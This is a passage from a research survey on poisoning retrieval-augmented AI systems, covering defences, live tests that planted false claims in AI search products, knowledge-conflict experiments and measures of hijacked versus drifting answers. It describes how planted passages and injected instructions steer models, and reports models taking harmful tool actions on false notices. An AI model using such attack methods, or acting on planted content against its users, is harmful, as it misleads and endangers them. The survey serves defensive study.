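| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious passages and resolves contradictions | 5% | 4% |

The seventh defence, another filter, did no better than the perplexity filter. These filters detect odd text, but a language model can write a false paragraph that reads normally.

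TrustRAG looks very effective here, holding the success rates of all seven attacks that aim at a false answer to between 3% and 6% while the system answered about 70% of the questions correctly. It was much less effective in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, which used Llama-3-8B and a reranker. There it lowered the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 34.8% to 21.8% and that of the paper's own attack from 72.2% to 48.0%. It also made the system about five times slower, at 16.75 minutes per 100 questions instead of 3.38. A defence that asks the model to spot contradictions probably depends on the model's ability, so a result for one model may not carry over to another.

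Test results also cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that its four-step defence excludes planted passages with high probability under certain assumptions.

1. The system asks the model the user's question once for each retrieved passage, with only that passage in the context.
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether two statements contradict each other, compares every pair of answers.
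3. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages, on the assumption that an attacker finds it harder to plant a text near the top of the search results.
4. The model answers the question again using only that group.

If four passages date the Harwick Bridge to 1932 and one dates it to 1938, the four that give 1932 form the largest consistent group. If only one passage gives each date, the higher-ranked passage takes precedence.

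To state the guarantee, let *k* be the number of retrieved passages, of which the attacker controls at most a fifth, and let *m* be the number of clean ones. Let ε₁ be the largest probability that the NLI model reports a contradiction between two clean answers, and ε₂ the largest probability that it misses a contradiction between a clean answer and a planted one. The theorem requires that, for some small constants μ (between 0 and ½) and δ (between 0 and 1),

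ε₁ < μ / *m*  and  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ) · e · *m*)

where e ≈ 2.718. If *k* is large enough, the chosen group then contains no planted passage with probability at least 1 − e^(−O(*k*)). In other words, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more passages. With an NLI model that never made mistakes, the method would select exactly the clean passages as long as the attacker controlled fewer than half.

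The condition on ε₁ is strict. If the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls two of them, *m* is 8. Because μ is below ½, the NLI model's false contradiction rate must then be less than 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With 40 clean passages, the limit drops to 1.25%. The NLI model that Shen and colleagues use makes errors on about 9% of a standard test and about 30% of a deliberately difficult one, but those tests count every kind of error, so they don't show whether the condition holds. The theorem also gives no figure for a context as small as ten passages.

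The proof also assumes that the clean passages are relevant to the question. Retrieved passages often aren't, so Shen and colleagues have the model reply "I don't know" to an unhelpful passage and then discard that passage. This can raise the attacker's share of the passages. If the attacker controls two passages out of ten and six of the clean ones are irrelevant, the attacker controls half of what remains. The guarantee covers only planted text. If every clean passage repeats the same outdated fact, the method will select them all, and the answer will be grounded but false.

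ReliabilityRAG prevented most of the accuracy loss from an injected instruction when Shen and colleagues tested it. They put the instruction into one of ten passages and had GPT-4o-mini answer Natural Questions. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the poisoned passage ranked first and to 41.0% when it ranked last. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy was 66.0% without an attack, 59.6% with the poisoned passage first and 65.4% with it last. The pattern was similar for planted false statements. The method requires one extra call to the model for every retrieved passage.

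### Falsehoods that nobody planted

Researchers wrote the false passages in all of these experiments, usually with a language model, and each passage asserted one clear answer. Misinformation on the web is messier because it leaves things out, mixes truth with error, and often doesn't answer the user's question directly. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a test of how systems handle this kind of misinformation.

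Zeng and colleagues took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and reduced its verdicts to true or false, with about half in each group. For each claim they searched Google for Reddit posts on the subject, which gave a corpus of 16,331 documents. GPT-4 then judged each claim using one document at a time. They labelled a document supporting if GPT-4 reached the right verdict with it and misleading if it reached the wrong one. They labelled 16.4% of the documents supporting, 11.1% misleading and the rest irrelevant.

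Five models from 2023 and 2024 then judged the claims, first without documents and then with them. The instructions warned that the documents might be irrelevant or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | One misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
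| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |

Every model did worse with retrieval than without it. With ordinary retrieval, the loss was between 1.1 and 5.9 points. If the runs are treated as independent, a difference of less than about 2.6 points could be due to chance, even if each model judged all 2,648 claims. The smallest losses are therefore inconclusive on their own, but the fact that all ten comparisons went in the same direction suggests a real effect. The conference version of *Worse than Zero-shot?* adds that human annotators consistently did better than the systems.

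The losses were small partly because the retriever often missed the misleading documents. It returned at least one for 21.3% of claims when it fetched a single document and for 44.8% when it fetched five. When Zeng and colleagues gave the models a misleading document directly, every model did worse than random guessing.

That last column exaggerates how easily the models are misled. A document was labelled "misleading" because GPT-4 had reached the wrong verdict with it, so the test selects documents with which one language model had already failed. GPT-4 might also have got some of these claims wrong with no document at all. The comparison is also between accuracy on claims that have a misleading document and accuracy on all the claims, and the former may be harder.

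Some of the misleading documents were accurate. In one example, the model judged a claim about job growth in the 2000s using a retrieved document that gave correct figures for 2024. A defence that removes false documents would have left this one in place.

RAGuard suggests that an ordinary, unpoisoned web corpus lowers these systems' accuracy on political claims by a few points. It doesn't produce an ASR, because nobody chose a target answer or tried to get the documents retrieved, as an attacker would.

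### Tests on live AI search

AI search products are RAG systems whose corpus is the open web, where anyone can publish. Researchers can test one by putting a false claim online and later asking the product about it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week. The tools did not pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried.

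The failures are at least as informative as the success, because one successful planted claim shows only that the attack is possible. Citing a page is a weaker outcome than giving the target answer, since a tool can cite a page while expressing doubt about it.

Other live tests have involved one or two claims. Lily Ray, a search specialist writing in Search Engine Journal, describes publishing an article on her own blog in January 2026 about a Google search update that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, presented the update as fact, even though the article said Google had approved it over leftover pizza. Ray's result shows that an answer can be fully grounded and still be false. A BBC journalist ran a similar test with a fictitious post on a personal site.

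Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran a larger test in late 2025. PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search* reports that the company invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread conflicting stories about the firm across the web, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost every platform used made-up details from third-party pages, even though the firm's own website denied them. Ahrefs presented this as AI choosing lies over truth. Roger Montti, a writer at Search Engine Journal, objected that Ahrefs had missed the significance of its findings.

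It is hard to call any of these answers a lie, because the firm did not exist and a platform that preferred its official website would also have repeated fiction. The test does show that a denial on a company's own site may not be enough to stop platforms from repeating a more detailed story published elsewhere.

People have reportedly been deceived outside experiments too. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used poisoned AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a false alarm at the investigative newsroom ProPublica. A real company had a fictional website, and Google's AI answers helped persuade Elliott that his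 reporting had missed something major. The phone numbers listed for a supposed multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office, which was one clue that something was wrong. Such cases show that the harm is real, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. The article cites work from Cornell Tech on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. After a policy change, a test from January 2026 may not describe how the same product behaves in December.

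### What live tests cannot control

In the laboratory, a researcher can run the same question on the same corpus with and without the planted passage, but there is no clean copy of the live web to compare against, and the index changes during the test. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, followed several AI platforms for 52 days to see how quickly they picked up new information. Some took hours and others a day or two, but two never updated. A week-long test of a planted claim would have recorded those two as resistant to it, when the claim might not have reached them.

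Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Seer Interactive's *Can a prompt undo years brand building?* cites a finding by the search analyst Kevin Indig that only 2.3% of citations stayed the same across three runs of the same prompts. Both Seer reports come from a company that sells advice on AI search, and this figure is second-hand. If the true figure is near that low, a researcher who asks once and sees the false claim learns little about how often other users would see it.

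Personalisation may also make the researcher's answer differ from everyone else's, since a product may take account of the user's location, language, account history or earlier messages. Researchers can reduce this effect by using fresh accounts and several locations, but they can't inspect what the product does with the information it has. Those who have just published a false article are especially poor stand-ins for an ordinary user, because they know the exact phrase to search for.

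Researchers testing a product usually can't see the full context. The product may list the pages it cites, but not every passage that the retriever returned or the reranker dropped. If the false claim doesn't appear in the answer, the researcher can't tell whether the system never found the page or found it and rejected it. The two cases would call for quite different conclusions about how well the product resists manipulation.

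The choice of claim may matter most. Researchers have good reason to invent a concept, a brand or a software update, since a false claim about a real disease or a real person could hurt someone. But an invented subject has no other sources, so the retriever can return only the planted page, and the model has no parametric knowledge that could contradict it. In RAG Security Bench, five competing passages cut the success of most attacks to a fraction of its original level. Live tests on invented subjects have no such competition, so their results are weak evidence of how often a planted falsehood would succeed on a subject that other people have written about.

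## When does a model accept a false passage over what it already knows?

A model has some parametric knowledge of most subjects, though not of the invented ones in live tests. It may have learned in training that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932 and then receive a passage that gives 1938. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict and want to know which date the model gives.

In the usual experiment, the researcher first asks the model a question without documents and records its answer, called the model's prior. The researcher then takes a genuine passage that contains the correct answer, changes that one fact, and gives the model the altered passage with the same question. If the prior was right and the new answer repeats the altered fact, the passage has overridden the model's knowledge. Yigit-Sert's override rate is based on a similar comparison, but in the usual experiment the researcher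 also controls how far the false fact is from the true one.

### The size of the lie and the strength of the prior

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, ran this experiment with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They multiplied most numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names and places they used slight, significant and comical variants, such as "Miameme" for Miami in the comical set. Newer models have since replaced all six they tested. The first three columns below cover cases where the model's prior answer was right and the passage was false, and the last covers cases where the prior answer was wrong and the passage was right.

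| Model (2024) | Followed the false passage | Kept the correct prior | Gave neither | Followed a true passage over a wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

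The last column matters because a model that ignored every passage would never fall for a false one. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of biomedical questions, gives this opposite failure its own measure, over-reliance on parametric knowledge:

P(OR) = (questions answered wrongly both without documents and with a correct passage) / (questions answered wrongly without documents)

Claude Opus followed false passages about half as often as GPT-4o did, but followed true passages just as often as GPT-4o, so a model can resist false passages without becoming less likely to follow true ones.

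All the models followed a passage less often when its claim was further from the answer they gave from memory. One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which the source document gives as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3 mg or 300 mg. If the same pattern holds for bridges, a model is more likely to accept a planted "1938" than a planted "1638".

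Models also followed a false passage less often when they were more confident in their first answer. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the words of that answer. For each increase of ten percentage points in that probability, the model followed the passage between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less often, so even a very confident model still followed it quite often.

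This signal can also serve as a simple defence. The system answers once with the passage and once without, ranks each answer's confidence against other answers produced the same way, and keeps the higher-ranked one. On questions where either the model's prior answer or the passage was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. However, the model wrongly kept its prior answer roughly four times as often, up from a low level.

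### False evidence that looks sound

ClashEval changes only one fact in a passage, but an attacker can also supply arguments and invented evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write three kinds of false claims based on real news articles, ranging from overt falsehoods to subtle distortions. A group of language models then wrote supporting evidence and revised it to remove conflicts with well-known facts. Other models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5, released in 2025, gave these average ratings:

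| Evidence shown with the claim | Overt falsehood | Truth mixed with error | Subtle distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| Baseline false evidence | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| After one round of revision | 2.39 | 3.28 | 3.57 |
| After three rounds | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |

The baseline evidence slightly lowered GPT-5's ratings of the two subtler kinds of claim, while the revised evidence roughly doubled them. Its ratings of subtle distortions rose less on health, where they reached 3.21, than on sport, where they reached 4.08. Across the models tested, the evidence also changed practical advice, replacing a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29% of cases.

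It is less clear that GPT-5 made a mistake. The claims came from news stories that it may have had little information about, and human experts judged 89.5% of the false evidence credible. Credible evidence for an unfamiliar claim should make a reader somewhat more confident in the claim. A rating of 3.91 is also a much weaker endorsement than an answer that states the claim as fact.

### Health questions put to GPT-5

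Questions with settled medical answers come closer to testing a real conflict between a document and what the model knows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts. The model received a single document with each question, and another model judged whether the reply took the medically correct side. The table shows GPT-5's share of correct replies to neutrally worded questions.

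| Document in the context | COVID-19 | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Accurate page | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Misleading page by a human author | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Accurate page with its facts inverted by a language model | 82.9% | 37.1% |
| Argument for the wrong answer, written from scratch by a language model | 31.1% | 2.6% |

The most worrying result is GPT-5's drop to 2.6% accuracy when it was given one invented document and nothing to contradict it. From memory, it had answered about four in five of the general health questions correctly. GPT-4.1, an earlier model, scored 4.4% in the same test, so the newer model was no more resistant.

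The first row covers so few questions that its 95% interval for general health runs from about 67% to 96%. The other rows cover 121 to 229 documents each, but several documents share each question, so the effective sample sizes are smaller. Neither limitation could explain a fall from 81.6% to 2.6%.

GPT-5 was about equally accurate from memory on both groups of questions, yet it resisted false documents far better on COVID-19. A model's accuracy without documents is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists false ones. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers put more effort into countering COVID-19 misinformation during training. The ClashEval result on confidence points to a related explanation, which is that a model can be right about two subjects but much more confident about one of them.

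GPT-5 has since been superseded, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Igoe, Grand and colleagues ran a closely related experiment with newer models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol up to 16 real results from biology, one at a time, and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The models changed their estimates by more than the results justified. Because the evidence was genuine, the experiment doesn't measure how often models accept false passages, but it suggests that newer models still give too much weight to the context.

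### How many passages agree

Models have the most trouble resisting a false document when it is the only one they are given. In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks with one planted passage among five succeeded about half as often as attacks with all five planted. Wu and colleagues got a similar effect by adding four documents on related subjects to the altered one. The share of cases in which the model abandoned a correct prior answer for the false passage fell from 58.2% to 38.3% for GPT-4o and from 28.7% to 23.7% for Claude Opus.

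The extra documents were picked for similarity to the question and did not have to contain the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from dilution. Claude Opus also became worse at using a true passage, which fits this explanation. It followed a true passage over a wrong prior 77.8% of the time with five documents, down from 90.1% with one document.

Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mixed sets of ten passages on the health questions and found that it could stay accurate when helpful evidence appeared alongside false passages. Operators can act on this finding through the retriever, which determines whether a true passage appears with the false one.

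### Authority and tone

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared styles of persuasion. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with misinformation in support of one wrong option. Their misinformation susceptibility rate (MSR) counts only questions that the model first answers correctly:

MSR = (questions answered correctly without documents, but with the promoted wrong option once the misinformation is present) / (questions answered correctly without documents)

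Unlike the override rate, the MSR leaves out other wrong answers. The misinformation came in three versions, built on logical argument, credibility or emotion. Six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, answered three sets of questions. When the misinformation was in the same message as the question, the MSR averaged 69.5% for credibility, 63.8% for logic and 59.9% for emotion across the 18 combinations of model and question set. Credibility had a higher MSR than logic in 16 of the 18, a consistent but modest advantage. Extending the logical version from one paragraph to three raised the MSR in some cases and lowered it in others.

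The user's wording can also lend authority to a wrong answer. In the health experiment, some versions of a question favoured the wrong answer, for instance by attributing it to the user's doctor. Without documents, GPT-5 answered 22 of the 27 general questions correctly in neutral wording and 18 in the leading wording. With an accurate page in the context, it scored 98.7% in both cases. With a misleading page, it scored 43.4% in neutral wording and 36.5% in the leading wording, so the user's mistaken assumption and the false page together lowered accuracy more than either did alone.

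### Instruction tuning

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions. This instruction tuning could make a model more willing to accept whatever a user supplies. Han and colleagues tested this by comparing four small open-weight models with their base versions. They put the misinformation in a separate message, labelled as coming from either the user or the assistant. These are the MSRs on questions from Natural Questions.

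| Model | User's message, base | User's message, tuned | Assistant's message, base | Assistant's message, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Every tuned model accepted 16 to 40 percentage points more misinformation from the user than its base version did. All four base models were more easily misled by the assistant's message than by the user's. After tuning, all except Qwen2.5 were more easily misled by the user's message.

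The comparison is imperfect because each version is tested only on the questions it can answer, so the base and tuned percentages cover different questions. Base models also have no built-in conversation format, so the researchers had to improvise one. Differences this large would probably remain without these problems, at least for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

Placement mattered for GPT-4o as well. On the same questions, its MSR was 55.6% with the text in a separate user message, 48.1% with the text and question together, and 27.6% with the text in the assistant's message. Putting the text in the assistant's message is not a reliable defence, however, because on the TruthfulQA questions, moving it there from the question's message raised the rate slightly, from 47.1% to 49.2%.

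### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model that its documents may be wrong. Han and colleagues told models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect. On Natural Questions, this instruction cut GPT-4o's average MSR by 69.1%, from about 44% to about 14%. GPT-4o mini's MSR, which started at about 75%, fell by only a fifth, and the four open-weight models hardly changed.

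A warning can also make a model less accurate when its documents are good. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) told models to report a conflict whenever the context contained more than one answer. That instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary passages with no conflict, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

### Acting on a claim the model distrusts

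A model that recognises a false claim may still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 196 false notices, each paired with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. Some of the false notices asked for payments or login details, and others gave false schedules, locations or procedures. The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to carry out the action, and it was given simulated tools for doing so. The table gives the share of false notices on which each model took the harmful action.

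| Model | No rating step | Rating first | Notices it rated 3 or lower | Rating first, plus a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% |

Expressing distrust of a false notice did little to stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the only commercial model in the group, refused every request for payment or credentials but acted on 48% of the other false notices, despite rating their credibility at an average of 1.7 out of 7. It seems to have responded more to the kind of action requested than to whether the notice was true.

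When models were not first asked to rate credibility, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. An experiment that begins by asking for a rating will therefore tend to make models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but some of the apparent gain in safety came from models acting less often in general. Gemini's completion of legitimate requests fell from 89% to 48%, and Llama's from 96% to 78%.

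The notices concerned fictional organisations, so the models had no parametric knowledge to check them against, which made a false meeting place hard to spot. *Beyond Belief* therefore provides little evidence about whether a model will give up a fact it knows. The user had also asked for the action directly. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. The results are still a reason to check what a model does with a false claim as well as what it writes about it.

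### Should the model have followed the passage?

All of these experiments count accepting a false passage as a failure, but one of the three tasks in FaithEval, by Ming and colleagues, counts it as a success. The task pairs each of about 1,000 school science questions with an invented text that supports a wrong answer, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, and the model scores a point for giving the text's false answer.

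GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without any context. When given the invented texts, it gave the answer they supported 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues interpret this as a serious lack of faithfulness, because people could find the supported answer in 95% of sampled cases. A poisoning benchmark would report the same 47.5% as an attack success rate, for which lower is better.

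Suppose the context contains only the planted passage, which dates the Harwick Bridge to 1938. The two kinds of test would mark three possible replies as follows.

| Reply | FaithEval's counterfactual rule | Poisoning benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| "1938" | Right | Attack succeeded |
| "1932" | Wrong | Attack failed |
| "The document gives 1938, but the bridge opened in 1932" | Right, because it mentions 1938 | Attack succeeded under substring matching, failed if a judge looks for endorsement |

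There are good reasons for a model to follow the context. A user who uploads a contract and asks for the notice period wants the one in that contract, even if the model learned a different one as standard. A historian studying the errors in an old guidebook likewise wants to know what the guidebook says. Retrieval is also partly meant to correct the model. If a model rejected whatever contradicted its training, an operator couldn't update its answers by changing the documents, the way Lewis and colleagues did for questions about political leaders.

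Wu and colleagues argue instead that a model "should not blindly repeat information" from its context and should weigh it against what it knows. They cite Google's AI summaries, which in 2024 advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved satirical or mistaken pages. People who ask a search engine about pizza want correct information about pizza. They didn't choose the page the answer came from and may never see it.

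The ClashEval figures show why neither rule works everywhere. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% with a correct passage. Always relying on memory would therefore beat always relying on the passage only if more than about half of the passages were false. For the news questions, 8.8% of which it answered correctly from memory, more than nine passages in ten would have to be false. A model that can tell which passages to doubt does better than either rule, and Claude Opus already had some of that ability in 2024.

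Much of the dispute goes away once the question is precise. The answer is 1938 if the user asks what opening date the document gives for the Harwick Bridge, but 1932 if the user asks when the bridge opened. In a deployed system, the user usually asks the second question, while the operator has told the model in hidden instructions to stick to the documents. The wording of those instructions affects how often the model follows a passage. In ClashEval, GPT-4 did so less often when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgement than when the prompt required it to adhere strictly to the context.

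The third reply in the table serves both kinds of user because it reports what the document contains and corrects the error, but neither style of scoring reliably rewards it. FaithEval would score this reply the same as a bare "1938", and a poisoning benchmark that uses substring matching would count the reply as a hijack.

The choice of rule also affects what developers aim for. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval and counts an answer as correct if it follows the counterfactual premise. A developer who trained a model to do better on that part of the suite could make the model easier to mislead with planted false passages.

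## Do manipulated sources make a model invent things, or only repeat them?

An answer that repeats a false passage is grounded, whether or not the model should have followed it, because the model invented nothing. But a planted passage might also lead the model to a wrong answer that appears nowhere in its context, such as "1941" for the Harwick Bridge. The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how often this happens, because it counts only hijacks.

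The evidence so far suggests that models mostly repeat what manipulated sources say. When researchers poison a corpus, models give the target answer much more often and other wrong answers only slightly more often. In some experiments, however, a large share of the damage is unexplained because the researchers did not compare the remaining wrong answers with the passages the model received.

### Where the answers go

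Lee and Kim counted correct answers, hijacks, abstentions and drift (other wrong answers) for 2,982 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 under three conditions. In the clean condition, the retriever searched an unaltered copy of Wikipedia. In the attack condition, they planted six passages per question, and on average about four were among the ten passages that the retriever placed in the context. In the forced-exposure condition, they set the context themselves, giving every model six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer and two fillers.

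These are the results for the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B in a pipeline that combines learned vectors with a reranker.

| Outcome | Clean | Attack | Forced exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.7% | 34.9% | 18.9% |
| Hijack | 1.2% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Abstention | 20.4% | 14.2% | 36.0% |
| Drift | 31.7% | 33.2% | 23.8% |

The attack added about 490 hijacks but only about 45 cases of drift, and it reduced abstentions by about 185. Hijacks rose by more than correct answers fell, which suggests that the planted passages led the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

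The other four models behaved similarly. Across all five models and two retrieval pipelines, the attack raised hijacks by 13.5 to 20.9 percentage points and drift by 1.3 to 5.3 points, while abstentions fell every time. An increase in drift as small as Qwen2.5-72B's could be due to chance, but drift rose in all ten combinations of model and pipeline, so the attack probably does increase it slightly.

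A small net change in drift can result from larger changes that offset each other. For example, some correct answers could turn into drift while an equal number of drifting answers turned into hijacks. Lee and Kim therefore took the questions that each model had answered correctly in the clean condition and recorded how it answered them under forced exposure.

| Model | Still correct | Hijack | Abstention | Drift |
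|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 26.2% | 31.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.5% | 21.0% | 46.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 26.9% | 39.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.1% | 26.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% |

Conflicting passages lead models to give new wrong answers that nobody targeted. For three of the five models, this happened about half as often as a hijack. The scoring rule explains little of this, since comparing wordings more leniently changed these rates by at most two points.

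Forced exposure is deliberately harsh, giving the model three planted passages for every one that supports the correct answer. Lee and Kim describe it as a test of how a model resolves conflict, not of how often an attack would succeed in practice. The prompt also included a worked example whose correct answer was "Unknown", which probably made models abstain more often than they would without it.

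### Why drift is not a count of inventions

Drift was already common in the clean condition. One of the researchers labelled 250 of these drifted answers, drawn from all five models. Of those, 84% did differ from the correct answer, while 15% were correct but the strict matching rule had missed them.

These labels don't record whether any passage supported the wrong answer, so they don't show how many of the answers were fabrications.

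Some of the drift under forced exposure was probably repetition. A language model wrote the planted passages, which did not always clearly support the target answer. Lee and Kim inspected 100 sets of passages by hand, and 76 met their strictest standard. On those 76 questions, hijacks averaged 3.6 points higher than in the full set, while the stronger models' drift was four to six points lower. The sample is small, but these differences are consistent with repetition. If a planted passage is muddled, a model may repeat some other false detail from it, and the scoring will count that answer as drift.

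Two models can have almost the same ASR but differ widely in how often they abstain or drift. Under forced exposure, the ASR was 21.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 21.0% for the 2025 model GPT-OSS-120B. But Qwen abstained on 36.0% of questions and drifted on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%. This difference matters to operators because users can see when a system declines to answer but may not notice when an answer is wrong.

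However, GPT-OSS may not be so prone to wrong answers. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the experiment's length limit cut off between 14% and 23% of its replies on these questions. Every unfinished reply counted as drift. Without these replies, GPT-OSS's drift would have been between 18% and 27% of all questions, close to the rates for the other models.

### Six copies or six versions

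The wording of the planted passages also affects which kind of wrong answer the model gives. Lee and Kim tested this on 500 questions, again under forced exposure, by giving Qwen2.5-72B either six near-identical copies of one planted passage or six differently worded passages.

| Outcome | Near-identical copies | Varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Hijack | 4.0% | 22.8% |
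| Abstention | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Drift | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The model answered slightly fewer questions correctly with the copies than with the varied passages, so the copies did at least as much damage, even though they look almost harmless by ASR alone.

Lee and Kim attribute the difference in hijacks to diversity, since passages in different words look like independent sources that agree. Diversity may explain that difference, but it doesn't explain why copies of a false claim would lead the model to a third answer. The copied passage may sometimes have promoted something other than the recorded target, in which case all six copies would share the flaw and a model that repeated them would appear to drift. Comparing the drifting answers with the copied passages would test this. Copies are also easier for an operator to detect, because a simple filter for overlapping words caught all of them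 and none of the varied sets.

### The missing values in the building regulations

A study with a newer model found a much larger gap between the damage and the ASR. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports attacks on a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system uses LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves text chunks along with a graph of the entities and relations described in them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, wrote the answers.

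He wrote 150 questions, planted one, three or five false passages for each, and asked each question three times. A reply counted as a successful attack only if it lacked the correct value, contained the planted one and was not a refusal. The thesis also reports how often replies lacked the correct value, regardless of what replaced it. The table averages the results for the two halves of the question set, which He poisoned separately.

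| Planted passages per question | Correct value missing | Successful attack | Correct value missing, attack not successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 13.3% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 47.8% | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 61.1% | 24.2% | 36.9% |

With five planted passages, about six in ten answers lacked the correct value. Only about one in four answers gave the planted value instead, so more than a third contained neither.

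Refusals can account for only a small part of this remainder. In a later run on one of the poisoned corpora, the system refused 14 times in 450 replies, compared with 12 times on the clean corpus. Half of those replies were to questions with planted passages. Even if all 14 refusals were in that half, they would make up about 6% of it, while the remainder for the same corpus was 38%.

In the other replies, the model might have taken a number from a neighbouring rule, answered only part of a question that asked for several values, repeated the planted claim in a form that the scoring missed, or made up a number. The scoring can't separate these cases because it checks only for the correct value, the planted value and a refusal.

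Much of the damage from poisoning may consist of partial or mixed answers. In one run on a poisoned corpus without defences, the marking scheme graded 297 of 437 answers as correct and only 16 as incorrect, so the other 124 must have fallen in between.

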